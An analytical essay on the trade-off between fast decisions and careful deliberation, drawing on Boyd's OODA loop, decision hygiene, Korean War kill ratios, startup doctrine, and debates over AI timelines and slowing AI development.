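# Deciding fast or deciding carefully: tempo arguments, deliberation and the cost of delay

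## What it means to decide fast or to deliberate

Deliberation is the time and effort someone puts into a choice before committing to it, and deciding fast means committing with little of either. Some military writers and company founders hold that the side that decides faster tends to win, so deliberation is mostly a disadvantage. Psychologists who study judgment have more often worried about people who settle on a first impression and never reconsider it.

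Suppose a research group of ten people has a plan for the coming year, and somebody proposes stopping for two weeks to review it. If they skip the review, they could lose by choosing badly, because they may spend the year on experiments that another group has already run or that could never have settled the question. If they hold the review, they could lose by choosing late, because everything they produce comes out two weeks later, and a result may be worth very little if it arrives after the people who needed it have made up their minds.

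A year has about 50 working weeks, so a two-week review leaves 48 and has to make the work done in them a little over 4% more valuable to make up for the lost time. That improvement is easy to achieve if nobody has ever examined the plan, but fairly hard if the group went through it last month. The calculation holds only if every week is worth the same, which isn't true when there is a deadline.

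A group can also suffer both losses at once. It can argue for two weeks and still pick the wrong project, or pick the wrong one in an afternoon and finish late because it had to start again. And delay doesn't always involve deliberation. A plan can sit in a director's inbox for two weeks without anyone thinking about it, which delays the work as much as a two-week review would.

### Speed and tempo

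People who praise speed often conflate deciding quickly, carrying out the decision quickly and responding quickly to new information. A research group might decide in an afternoon and then take eleven months over the experiments. It might do both quickly and still be slow to respond when a rival publishes something that makes half the plan pointless. These problems need different remedies. If deciding takes two weeks and carrying out the decision takes 48, halving the decision time saves one week, while working 10% faster saves more than four.

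*Being Faster*, a chapter in the U.S. Marine Corps' tactics manual, counts the time taken at every stage. A battalion staff that plans for a day is slower than one that plans for an hour, and a tank battalion that needs three hours to refuel is slower than one that needs two. The chapter also quotes General George Patton distinguishing haste from speed. For Patton, haste meant committing troops without proper reconnaissance or supporting fire, so that they went into action early but finished slowly. Speed meant preparing first, so that the time under fire was short. This is a commander's maxim rather than a measurement, but it shows that a slower decision can lead to faster execution.

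Tempo is the rate and rhythm at which a side decides and acts, measured against its opponent or its surroundings. The U.S. Marine Corps' basic doctrine, *MCDP 1 Warfighting*, states that "speed over time is tempo" and that only relative speed matters in war. The U.S. Army's manual of terms, quoted in The Fivecoat Consulting Group's *Tempo*, defines it as "relative speed and rhythm", measured against the enemy. *Being Faster* uses the Falklands war of 1982 as an example. The British Army moved slowly, over bad ground in terrible weather, and men carried much of its material on their backs. But the Argentines hardly moved at all once they had taken up their positions, so the British kept the initiative throughout.

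If tempo is relative, a side can gain it by slowing the other down as well as by hurrying. It also has time to think for as long as the other side is standing still. *Being Faster* builds on the theory of US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described conflict as competing cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, but it doesn't tell commanders always to act as early as possible. It warns that defenders often counterattack too soon and merely push the enemy back, when a little patience would have let them cut him off.

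An article from the Marine Corps Association criticises *MCDP 1* for having an elementary view of time. It argues that the doctrine addresses only frequency, with the single instruction to be faster than the adversary, and neglects how long a conflict lasts, when opportunities open and in what order things happen. This criticism seems about half right. *MCDP 1* does describe a rhythm of "fast, slow, fast again", because nobody can keep up a high speed indefinitely, and it counts calculating patience as a form of boldness. But its passage on speed gives very little guidance on when to wait.

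The research group has surroundings to keep up with, though no enemy in the military sense. If the systems it studies go out of date every six months, a plan that takes two years to change is slow, even if the group's meetings are quick.

### Decision hygiene

How well a group deliberates is separate from how long it takes. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein discuss this in *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), where "noise" means unwanted variability in judgments, as when two equally qualified people reach very different answers on the same case. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Kahneman, Sibony and the strategy scholar Dan Lovallo reported that when organisations check for noise, evaluations by supposedly interchangeable professionals often differ by 50% or more.

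Decision hygiene is a set of routine procedures that reduce error in judgment. Sibony explained in the Inquirer's *Why group discussions often make decisions worse* that the name reflects the procedures' preventive purpose, which is to keep noise from appearing. Just as a doctor washes her hands without knowing which germs are on them, a group can follow these procedures without knowing which bias it would otherwise have fallen into. According to a review of the book, strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the book also recommends finding better judges or appointing an observer to watch a decision for signs of bias. Three of the practices matter most here.

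People make independent estimates before any discussion. In the research group, each of the ten members would rank the possible projects in writing before anyone spoke, because impressions from the first minutes of a meeting tend to strongly influence its outcome.

They then judge the parts of the choice separately before judging the whole. The group might score each project on whether anybody needs the answer, whether the group has the skills and whether someone else is already doing the work. Each score should rest only on the evidence for that question, so that excitement about an idea doesn't raise the project's score for feasibility.

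People who deliberate also hold back their overall intuition until the end, and nobody argues for a favourite until all the scores are recorded. In a good job interview, according to Kahneman (quoted in the Conversable Economist, 2022), the interviewer likewise judges each dimension separately and "delays global evaluation until the end".

Kahneman had tried this on recruits to the Israeli Army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted later success poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old intuitive rating. An intuitive rating was still useful when the interviewer made it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

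Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony turned this into a general method for organisations, the mediating assessments protocol. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage of *Noise*, describes it as incorporating most of the book's decision hygiene strategies. Under the protocol, discussion ends at once if a fact rules out the option, such as accounting fraud at a company the board wants to buy.

Dozens of studies support structured interviews in hiring, but the case for extending the method to strategy rests largely on analogy. The main example in the *MIT Sloan Management Review* article is a single unnamed venture capital firm whose members felt that the method saved them time and improved some investments. According to the article, measuring the effects there will take years. A group could easily spend two months on a review without using any of the three practices, though all three could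 be done in an afternoon.

### When care becomes paralysis

Analysis paralysis can be defined as continuing to deliberate after the expected gain from more deliberation has fallen below the harm from the delay. People often use the term for any decision that takes longer than they would like, but the narrower definition is more useful.

Suppose the research group thinks there is a 20% chance that a week of review will turn up a flaw that would otherwise waste 20 weeks of work. The expected gain is 20% of 20, or four weeks, for one week of review, so the group should do it. Now suppose the week turns up nothing. Having ruled out the most likely flaws, the group puts the chance that a second week will find a flaw that serious at 3%. The expected gain is now 0.6 of a week for another full week of review, so continuing would be paralysis.

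Together, the two weeks still look worthwhile, with an expected gain of about four and a half weeks for the two spent. But nearly all of that gain comes from the first week, so a group that asks only whether its review was worth holding can miss that it went on too long. The group has to ask whether the next stretch of deliberation is worth the time, and a formal stopping rule, which fixes in advance when to stop, is one way to make sure somebody does.

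By this definition, a group isn't necessarily paralysed because it is slow. Six months of study before an expensive and permanent commitment may be worthwhile, while a team that argues for an hour over the name of a folder is probably paralysed. A review that finds nothing wasn't necessarily a mistake either, because the comparison uses what the group could reasonably expect beforehand. The definition is hard to apply in practice because the group has to guess the 20% and the 3%, and people who enjoy analysis may well guess too high.

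How much harm a mistake does depends largely on whether the group can easily undo the decision later. In Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015, Jeff Bezos called irreversible decisions one-way doors and reversible ones two-way doors. He argued that one-way doors call for slow, careful decisions with plenty of consultation. Most decisions, he wrote, are two-way doors, and individuals with good judgment or small groups should make those quickly. He thought that large organisations go wrong by using the heavy process for everything. A footnote adds that the opposite error is harder to see, because companies that habitually treat one-way doors lightly "go extinct before they get large". This limits what anyone can learn about speed from the habits of big, successful firms.

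The distinction between one-way and two-way doors is a simplification, since reversibility comes in degrees and changes with time. The research group can easily drop an experiment in its third week, but dropping it is harder once the group has hired two people to run it. If the group publishes a method for making an AI system more dangerous, it can't undo the publication. Waiting can also be irreversible if a deadline passes.

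Undoing a decision also requires somebody to notice that it was wrong. In his Amazon letter for the following year, Bezos argues for fast decisions on the condition that a company is good at spotting and correcting bad ones, in which case "being wrong may be less costly than you think". An online shop can learn within days that customers dislike a new page, but a research group may need a year to learn that its question was a poor one. By then, a decision that looked reversible has used up most of the budget.

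### Short timelines, and slowing AI

The time available matters as much as how bad a mistake would be, and people in AI safety disagree sharply about how much time there is. People with short timelines believe that AI able to automate AI research, or most skilled work, will arrive within about one to three years. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research called it plausible that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at a leading lab without any loss in capabilities. Believing in short timelines doesn't settle how dangerous such AI would be or what anyone should do about it, but it does make two weeks a bigger share of the time that remains.

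"Slow" can describe how a group makes decisions or how AI development proceeds. A group decides slowly when it thinks for longer before committing, while AI development slows when companies take longer to build more capable systems. A person can want either without the other. Many people with short timelines want AI development to slow down, and they may want that decided very quickly.

Nikola Jurkovic, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, thinks that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could well arrive by early 2028 if nobody intervenes. On this view, in many of the scenarios where the leading company fails to make its systems safe in time, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or "aggressive pacing" within six to twelve months. Jurkovic complains that most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that won't produce results that soon,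 and urges them to lobby the labs or the California government now. This urgency depends on the forecast, and the slower plans would look much better if there were ten more years to carry them out.

Others also want urgent action to slow AI development. Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, discussed with Reed when governments should slow the race to superintelligence. In Reed's summary, the careful answer is some time in the past and "the useful answer is now". US Senator Bernie Sanders's *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) calls for an immediate pause. In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers who had led the passage of AI safety laws cited the urgency of the situation and called on the labs to pace development together. By December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation to slow advanced AI.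 Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported critics' objections that the legislation would still allow dangerous progress.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement by AI company employees, separates the decision to develop tools for slowing AI from the decision to use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories asked the US government to support work on these technical and governance tools, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the statement for separating the groundwork for an intervention from a call to intervene immediately. The signatories want work on the tools to start quickly so that slowing AI is still an option when they know more.

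Long deliberation can also lead someone to favour fast AI development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the best time to launch superintelligence from a person-affecting stance, which roughly means counting what happens to particular people and giving no weight to creating new ones. Under many assumptions, his models favour developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Many philosophers reject the person-affecting stance, but Bostrom still reached his conclusion through careful deliberation.

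So a member of the research group who says "AI is moving too fast, so we should take our time over the plan" is confusing how fast AI should develop with how fast the group should decide. If AI is moving fast, the group's delay probably does more harm. Slowing AI would reduce that harm because less would change while the group was thinking, just as a slow opponent let the British take their time in the Falklands. Until AI slows, the group has to weigh its two weeks against the actual pace of AI development.

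## John Boyd's decision cycle and the claim that the faster side wins

The best-known argument that the faster side wins comes from John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel whose theory underlies the Marine Corps' tactics manual. Boyd flew fighters at the end of the Korean War and taught air combat for six years. After retiring in 1975, he studied military history, working backwards from the Second World War to Sun Tzu. He published almost nothing, so his theory survives mainly as briefing slides that he kept revising. The August 1987 versions make up most of *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), which Grant Hammond edited after Boyd's death.

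### From dogfights to decisions

Boyd began with what lets one fighter aircraft beat another. He wanted a plane that could gain and lose energy more quickly than its opponent while turning more tightly. Its pilot could slow and turn so abruptly that a pursuer would overshoot, and when chasing could stay inside the other plane's turn. Boyd called abrupt switches between manoeuvres "fast transients". A plane with a higher top speed may be worse at them, so even at this stage "fast" meant able to change manoeuvre quickly.

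In 1976, Boyd drew the lesson that "he who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." Chet Richards, who has applied Boyd's ideas to business, quotes it in *The Essence of Strategy* (2017). Boyd extended the lesson from dogfights to war in general in "Patterns of Conflict", the longest of the briefings.

Boyd's decision cycle, or OODA loop, consists of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means making sense of the observations, and every action gives people something new to observe. Boyd argued that a side should run at a faster tempo than its opponent or, better still, get inside the opponent's loop, which means changing the situation before the opponent has finished responding to it. His examples were the German defeat of France in 1940, the American F-86 against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976. Boyd thought the same thing happened in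 a brief dogfight and in the French campaign, which took weeks.

### How the slower side falls apart

Suppose two forces, Blue and Red, face each other across a river. Blue needs two hours to complete a decision cycle and Red needs five. At midnight Red's staff learn that Blue is massing at a bridge, and they start planning to defend it. At two o'clock Blue leaves a few trucks at the bridge and moves its troops to a ford upstream, where they cross at four. Red's reserves reach the bridge at five. Red's decision may have been excellent for the situation at midnight, but Blue's troops had left the bridge three hours before the reserves arrived.

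Boyd called this disorientation, which he defined as a mismatch between the events people observe or imagine and the events they have to react to. As Blue does the same thing again and again, Red's commander stops trusting the reports. Red's units have each seen only part of what happened, so they act on different pictures of it. They overreact to some threats and underreact to others because Blue's activity looks both menacing and ambiguous. Eventually Red's force breaks into "non-cooperative centers of gravity", each busy with its own emergency, and can no longer act as a whole.

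Boyd advised compressing one's own time and stretching out the opponent's, so jamming the opponent's radios for three hours might work as well as planning three hours faster.

Timing alone doesn't make the mismatches build up, though. Red looks at the map again at five and acts at ten, by which time Blue has moved at six, eight and perhaps ten. Red is two or three moves out of date, much as it was in the first round, and will be no further behind next week. Red's position gets worse only if something carries over from one round to the next.

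The historian Martin van Creveld, quoted in Stephen Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, compared the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two by the opponent. In chess this disadvantage is ruinous because a captured piece stays captured. If the players reset the board after every exchange, the slower one would keep losing exchanges but would never be in a worse position than at the start. Boyd's argument therefore needs the harm from one exchange to carry over to the next. The lasting harms he proposes are partly physical, such as isolated units, and largely psychological, such as fear and mistrust. They are plausible, but his slides contain no estimate of how quickly they accumulate or how quickly a rested army recovers from them.

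The mechanism also needs an opponent who reacts. Blue's trick works because Red rushes to the bridge. If Red has mined every crossing and means to stay put whatever happens, Blue can do very little to disorient it. Red might still lose, but to better troops or bigger guns. A deadline or an epidemic doesn't react at all, so it can't become confused. Whether the dangers from AI include an opponent who reacts in the right way is a separate question.

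The faster side's advantage also depends on repeated moves. If one irreversible choice settles the contest, the faster side cannot correct its mistakes or benefit from further mistakes by the slower side.

Blue also has to be able to see the effects of its own actions. Suppose it takes Blue six hours to learn whether the crossing succeeded. If it keeps deciding every two hours, each decision rests on a guess about what the last three achieved. Blue is then acting on an out-of-date picture too, and deciding faster only adds more guesses. Most campaigns meet this condition less well than a dogfight, where the pilot can see at once where the other plane has gone.

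Boyd advised going round the loop "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity", so he never relied on speed alone. One of his favourite cases, the German infiltration tactics of the First World War, relied heavily on concealment. Artillery fire forced defenders to keep their heads down while gas and smoke blocked their view. Small scattered groups then advanced, using the broken ground as cover. The defenders couldn't work out what was happening until the attackers were behind them, and deciding twice as quickly would have given them no more information.

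Boyd also described how to beat a fast attacker. In his defence against a blitzkrieg, the defender deliberately thins out some sectors and lets the attacker rush into them. The defender then uses delaying actions and baited retreats to bunch the attacker up or string him out, and strikes the main blow at his flank when he can't easily turn. In the same slides, Boyd warned against many shallow local actions across a wide front. These drain the forces needed for a decisive move, and troops under pressure are hard to withdraw, so what looks like energetic manoeuvre can become attrition.

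### Orientation and changes of rhythm

In his 1987 briefing "Organic Design for Command and Control", Boyd argued that rapid and varied action leads to confusion and finally chaos unless the people involved also have initiative and work in harmony. A side that speeds up without these can create in its own ranks the confusion it meant to cause the enemy. Harmony without variety also fails, because the force becomes rigid and predictable.

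Much of the briefing is about orientation, which depends on inherited dispositions, culture, earlier experience and new information. Boyd considered it the most important part of the loop because it affects how people observe, decide and act. Suppose Red's officers are convinced nobody would take an army across a ford. They probably won't post scouts there, and they may explain away a farmer's report of troops in the water. Cutting their planning time from five hours to two wouldn't correct this belief, so their reserves would still go to the wrong bridge and would get there sooner.

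Boyd's remedy was shared experience. People who have been through many varied situations together develop similar pictures of the world, so they can trust one another and leave a lot unsaid, which saves time otherwise spent on explicit orders. He took an example from van Creveld's account of the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. The Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish spent most of his time with his brigades or flying by helicopter between them, because he thought there was no alternative to looking into a subordinate's eyes. He also listened in on their radio networks, and once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a brigadier's headquarters. This made his orders, and those of the people under him, more likely to fit what was happening, even though it didn't make his own decision loop look efficient.

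Boyd's last version of the loop, a diagram from 1995, is much more complicated than four steps in a circle. New information, previous experience, culture and inherited dispositions interact within orientation. Arrows for "implicit guidance and control" lead from orientation directly to action and back to observation, so a practised person can act without a separate decision step. Boyd labelled the decision step a hypothesis and the action that follows a test of it.

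Richards treats the direct route as normal in a fight, and pairs it with constant learning that adds to a person's repertoire of actions. His slides quote the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who called a thousand days of practice discipline and ten thousand refinement. On this reading, people who act quickly have usually done the slow work beforehand, which makes it hard to say how long a loop takes. If a pilot acts on trained instinct, it may be more useful to compare pilots' years of training than the seconds they take to decide.

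Boyd's later account also leaves more room for slowing down. According to Hammond, rapidity for Boyd included being able "to know when to speed up or slow down". An observant enemy can learn the rhythm of a force that always moves at top speed. If Blue had moved every two hours for a week, Red could have started planning for where Blue would be at six.

US Marine Corps doctrine adopted the simpler loop. Boyd had influenced the Marines directly, lecturing on manoeuvre warfare for five years to every new officer on their basic course at Quantico. The stated purpose of the Corps' manual on command and control, *MCDP 6* (1996), which it still lists as current, is to help Marines decide and act faster than an adversary in any conflict on any scale. Although the manual came out more than a year after Boyd's final diagram, it presents the loop as a cycle of four phases. According to *MCDP 6*, the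 side that consistently completes the loop faster gains a growing advantage. Its chapter *Creating Effective Command and Control* opens with a claim from an earlier Marine Corps text that whoever consistently decides faster has "a tremendous, often decisive advantage".

The doctrine in *Warfighting* is subtler than the slogan. It allows for changes of pace and, in a passage that Richards quotes, praises communication through familiarity and trust, which is close to Boyd's point about shared orientation. But its claim that faster cycles bring a growing advantage, which is the easiest part to remember, is much stronger than the timing alone supports.

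### What "ahead" means in a mathematical model

Researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group have tried to describe rival decision loops mathematically. In *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model*, Kalloniatis and Zuparic (2015) treated each decision-maker as a hand moving round a clock face, whose position shows how far that person has got through the current cycle. They used the Kuramoto model, a standard description of things that fall into step, such as an audience clapping in rhythm. Each person has a natural speed, colleagues pull one another into step, and each side also pulls itself towards a position a chosen angle ahead of the other. These pulls depend on the sine of the remaining gap, so they are weak close to the target, strongest a quarter of a cycle away, and weak again as the gap nears half a cycle.

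In the worked example, Blue is a hierarchy of 21 people and Red is a random network of 21. Sixteen people on each side face an opponent directly. Blue tries to lead by an angle φ and Red only tries to keep level. If α is the lead that Blue actually has, then α changes at a rate of roughly

(0.503 − 0.551) + 0.305 sin(φ − α) − 0.305 sin α

The bracket is the difference between the two sides' average natural speeds, and Red's is higher. The middle term pulls Blue towards its target, and the last term represents Red catching up. When the three terms add up to zero, the lead stops changing.

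In Kalloniatis and Zuparic's model, being ahead therefore means holding a constant lead while each side stays internally in step. Both sides then go through the decision cycle at the same rate. Kalloniatis and Zuparic deliberately gave no advantage for lapping the opponent repeatedly, because two sides that do this are hardly responding to each other. The side with the slower natural speed can therefore lead, and in this case it does. This result is very different from the advice to complete more cycles than the enemy.

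Setting the rate to zero and rearranging gives Blue's steady lead, with a full cycle as 2π:

α = φ/2 − arcsin(0.079 / cos(φ/2))

Blue's lead is half of what it aims for, less a penalty that grows as it aims higher. If it aims to be 10% of a cycle ahead, it ends up about 4% ahead, and aiming for 25% yields about 11%. The best aim is 41%, which yields 16%. Aiming higher than that reduces the lead, to only about 8% at an aim of 47%. At 47.5%, Blue can't hold a steady lead. It slips a full cycle behind Red, locks on for a while and slips again.

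This is because half a cycle ahead is also half a cycle behind, as on a clock face. As Blue's aim approaches that point, the pulls that hold the two sides in a fixed relation cancel out, and nothing is left to offset Red's greater natural speed. Raw speed matters indirectly, because the slower Blue is by nature, the smaller the lead it can aim for.

If both sides try for the same lead, neither can hold much of one. As contact between them grows more intense, the members of Red who face Blue stay in step with their opponents, while the five who don't face anyone drift out of step. Past a certain intensity, those five lose all coherence. This is the closest the model comes to Boyd's picture of a force breaking into parts that no longer cooperate, and stronger contact causes it while Blue's speed stays the same.

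None of this shows that being ahead wins battles. *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) points out that earlier models of this kind treated the cycles separately from what the decisions were for. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) connects them to equations for how two forces wear each other down, but it assumes that the side ahead in its cycle fights better. The models are useful for working out what follows if a lead helps, including the odd result that a side can lose its lead by trying for too much, but evidence that a lead helps has to come from real fights.

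### The kill ratio in Korea

Proponents' most cited example from real combat is the air war over Korea. After the war, the US Air Force reported that F-86s had shot down ten MiG-15s for every F-86 lost. Boyd, who in 1977 put the ratio at about 11 to 1, found this puzzling because the planes seemed about equal on paper and the MiG could climb and accelerate better. He credited two features of the F-86. Its bubble canopy gave the pilot a better view, which helped with observing and orienting, and its hydraulic controls let the pilot turn a decision into a manoeuvre more quickly. American pilots therefore went through their decision loops faster, and their opponents became disoriented.

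Robinson, an officer in the Australian Army's history unit, accepted the 10 to 1 figure in an earlier book about Boyd but withdrew it after another historian corrected him. His article collects estimates from Walter Kross, a US Air Force officer, and from the historians Kenneth Werrell, Thomas Cleaver, and Douglas Dildy with Warren Thompson.

| Who made the estimate | MiG-15s lost for each F-86 | What it covers |
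|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | 10 | Whole war |
| Kross | 4.9 | June 1950 to December 1952 |
| Kross | 20 | Last six months |
| Werrell | 8.2 | Whole war |
| Dildy and Thompson | 5.8 | Whole war |
| Dildy and Thompson | 1.4 | Against two elite Soviet divisions |
| Dildy and Thompson | 9.1 | Against all other MiG-15 units |
| Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 | Whole war |

Cleaver's range is wide partly because his book gives 1.1 to 1.3 in one place and 1.3 to 1.5 in another. The estimates differ so much because the counts of both kills and losses are doubtful. The Air Force didn't count a plane as a combat loss if it got back to base, even if it never flew again. By 1952, a pilot could be credited with a kill from gun-camera film even if nobody had seen the MiG go down. Officially, enemy action caused only 110 of the 224 F-86 losses, a share that the Russian historian Igor Seidov found suspiciously low.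 The historian Michael Napier declined to offer a corrected ratio, since the MiGs were also fighting bombers and many other types of aircraft. Counting all of them, he found near parity between Soviet fighters and those on the United Nations side.

This evidence doesn't establish a single kill ratio, but the split in Dildy and Thompson's estimate is more informative than the overall number. The F-86's ratio was more than six times higher against the weaker units than against the two elite divisions. It had the same canopy and hydraulic controls in both cases, so if those features had produced its advantage, the ratios should have been similar. Most of the difference seems to have come from the pilots. When the Soviets replaced the two elite divisions with inexperienced ones in early 1952, the newcomers had no veterans to teach them and fought much less effectively.

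A follower of the later Boyd could reply that experience is part of orientation, so Korea supports him after all. This is fair, but if every kind of skill counts as better orientation, then any win by the better pilots supports the theory, and it is hard to imagine an air battle that would count against it.

Many MiGs also went down for reasons unrelated to which pilot decided faster. At very high speed the MiG-15 could become unstable, flip over and go into a spin, which the Russians called *valezhka*. A 1955 study from the University of Chicago noted that many kills were credited to F-86 pilots who never opened fire. American pilots also waited over Chinese airfields to catch MiGs as they took off or landed. According to Seidov, almost half of two Soviet divisions' losses between January and August 1952 happened this way.

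Other conditions affected the count in both directions. Soviet pilots, whose presence was secret, weren't allowed to follow damaged American planes out to sea, so some of those planes escaped. The Americans had better gunsights, and suits that helped them withstand hard turns. In the last months of the war there were many more F-86s, and after Stalin's death in March 1953 the remaining Soviet pilots tended to avoid combat because none wanted to be the last to die. Boyd arrived that month and flew 29 missions, so his own experience would have given him little reason to doubt a lopsided ratio.

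When the military historian Rodger Spiller wrote in the early 1980s that the loop rested on Korea, Boyd replied that it had come from anomalies in the flight tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17. If so, the collapse of the kill ratio undermines the theory's reputation more than its origins. But Robinson shows that Korea was the most prominent example in a 1978 version of Boyd's briefing and in much of the later writing about him. Flight tests also can't replace Korea as evidence for the theory, because showing that one aircraft switches manoeuvres more quickly than another doesn't show that an enemy who falls behind will panic.

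Boyd also listed other historical cases and, to his credit, included failures. His lists, as reproduced by Richards, contain twelve successful and five unsuccessful blitzkriegs, and the same numbers of guerrilla campaigns. But nobody measured how fast either side made decisions in any of them. The German army's methods worked in Russia in the summer of 1941 and failed the following winter, though they were much the same. Boyd himself notes, in a slide on the conquest of Poland, that the Germans had more forces than the Poles. Speed may well have helped in many of these campaigns, but we can't use the lists to separate its effect from those of numbers, surprise or weather.

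### Several opponents, insurgency and strategy

Boyd's duel also becomes less clear when a third group is involved. Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, added a group called Green to the clock-face model, which isn't trying to get ahead of anyone. Their example was Afghanistan after 2001, where NATO forces (Blue) were fighting the Taliban (Red) while training Afghan society (Green) to take over its own security. As Blue tried to get further ahead of Red, the order suddenly flipped, putting Green ahead of Blue. In one region of the model, this happened at the settings that gave Blue its greatest lead over Red. Blue came first, Green second and Red third only in a very narrow range.

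Zuparic and colleagues don't assume this is bad for Blue, which might let the population lead to gain its trust. Their model can't show whether it is bad, because it leaves out the purpose of the decisions. But it does weaken the assumption that a bigger lead over the enemy must be better overall, since a rhythm that suits one relationship can harm another.

*MCDP 6* acknowledges that any force runs many decision loops at once, not necessarily at the same speed. A platoon can outpace the platoon opposite while its headquarters is a week behind events. "The faster side" is therefore ambiguous when the sides are large organisations. A headquarters that speeds up may just send its platoons new orders before they have finished carrying out the old ones.

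Guerrilla wars can last for years even when each raid is quick. Boyd admired guerrillas because they strike and disappear more quickly than a regular army can respond. But of the twelve successful campaigns he listed, four lasted eight years or more, including 17 years in South Vietnam and 22 in China. In such a war, the government might react to every raid within an hour and still lose because people don't want to be ruled by it.

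Boyd understood that an army can't win over a population just by being quick. His plan for fighting guerrillas includes fast military operations, but it begins with competent government, justice and the visible punishment of corruption. A footnote adds that anyone who can't manage such a programme "might consider changing sides". His loop contributes little to these political measures.

Robinson points out that the MiG pilots' task was to stop bombers, and they could often do that while avoiding the F-86s entirely. China also had a longer-term aim, so it rotated all its MiG-15 units through the war to give as many pilots as possible some combat experience, and accepted the losses. Within four years a small force of trainees had become a large jet air force. On this account, the Chinese often lost the dogfights and still got what they wanted. A theory about winning exchanges can't account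 for that unless someone first asks what each side is trying to achieve.

Defenders answer that such criticism targets a version of the loop that Boyd never drew. Hammond writes that the familiar diagram with four arrows in a circle isn't Boyd's and "grossly oversimplifies" the idea. Richards counts getting inside the opponent's loop as only one of Boyd's four main ideas, alongside building an organisation that can do it, grand strategy, and the loop as a model of learning. Boyd's grand strategy aims to attract neutral parties and end a war on terms that don't lead to the next one. He advised creating mismatches for the enemy in battle, but thought that in dealing with everyone else a side should avoid any mismatch between what it claims to be and what it is.

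This reply is convincing as an account of Boyd, but it doesn't support the claim that the faster side wins. Robinson observes that Boyd's final, complicated loop has had little influence, while the early one spread through armies and well beyond them. People who tell a commander to speed up are normally relying on the early version. The later version advises, roughly, that a side should understand the situation better than its opponent and vary its pace. This advice is more sensible, but it gives no general reason to cut deliberation short, and sometimes it is a reason to deliberate longer.

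### Faster decisions with AI

In 2025 and 2026 much of the argument about military speed concerned AI. Armed forces were adopting software that sorts sensor data, suggests targets and drafts plans. Supporters mostly reasoned from the simple version of Boyd's loop, in which the side that moves faster from detecting a target to striking it has the advantage. Critics feared that officers would approve recommendations they had no time to check, and that two sides with such systems could escalate a crisis before anyone stepped in.

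Boyd had criticized an older version of this proposal. In "Organic Design" he listed several American failures of command, including the evacuation of Saigon and the attempt to rescue hostages in Iran (Desert One). He complained that the institutional response was more sensors, computers and displays, all tied into one giant system. He thought this treated hardware as the solution to a problem of human understanding.

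The objection applies only partly to AI, which can do some of the interpreting as well as the collecting. Software that goes through a night's images in a few minutes speeds up observation. Whether it improves orientation depends on how well its training matches the war at hand and whether officers can tell when it doesn't. Suppose Red's system has learned to recognise an attack by the number of trucks near a bridge. Blue's few trucks will fool it, and Red's reserves will set off for the wrong place within minutes instead of hours.

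Boyd's approach can also be dangerous when it succeeds. He wanted the enemy to overreact and underreact, which is reasonable in a dogfight but frightening when the enemy is a government with nuclear weapons, because its leaders have to understand the situation well enough to stop fighting.

However, faster software doesn't oblige anyone to act sooner. If it cuts Red's planning from five hours to two, Red's commander can send the reserves three hours earlier or use some of that time to send a scout to the ford. Scouting first is better if the situation is unclear and Blue is unlikely to do much harm in the meantime, but worse if Blue is already crossing the ford.

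## Startup doctrine: moving fast to learn and to arrive first

Startup founders and investors also praise speed, but unlike Boyd, they seldom expect to win by confusing an opponent. Their advice mixes three claims: a company learns more if it makes more attempts in a year, the first company to reach a market keeps it, and founders can undo most decisions, so mistakes do little harm.

Moving fast to learn can conflict with moving fast to arrive first. A company that hires 200 salespeople to reach a market first can't easily undo the hiring and will find it harder to try a different product the next month.

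### More attempts and more learning

The consultant George Stalk argued in *Time* (1988) that Japanese manufacturers were overtaking American ones partly by making small improvements often. Mitsubishi Electric improved one of its heat pumps every year from 1980 to 1984, adding integrated circuits, then microprocessors, a more efficient compressor, sensors and finer control of the motor. In 1985 an American manufacturer was still debating whether to use integrated circuits. Because the company took four or five years to develop a product, it couldn't have sold a heat pump with integrated circuits before about 1989.

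Stalk also thought that delay distorts what a company knows. He cited a model by Jay Forrester of MIT in which a shop waited 19 weeks for goods it ordered from the factory. When demand rose by 10%, the factory raised production by 40%, then cut it by 30%, and took more than a year to stabilize. With a shorter cycle, the managers would have seen real demand sooner and guessed less.

However, very little of the time these companies saved was thinking time. One of Toyota's suppliers cut its response time from 15 days to one by making smaller batches, rearranging the factory and getting rid of stocks of half-finished parts. According to Stalk, a product in a traditional factory gained value for at most 2.5% of the time it spent there and sat waiting for the rest. A company can remove this kind of delay without thinking any less about what to make.

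Eric Ries applied short cycles to finding out what customers want. In *The Lean Startup* (2011), he advised founders to build a minimum viable product (the simplest version that can teach them something), measure how customers respond, and use what they learn to decide whether to continue or "pivot" (change direction). He wanted founders to complete this build-measure-learn loop as quickly as possible, but to first plan it in reverse, deciding what they needed to learn before choosing what to measure and build.

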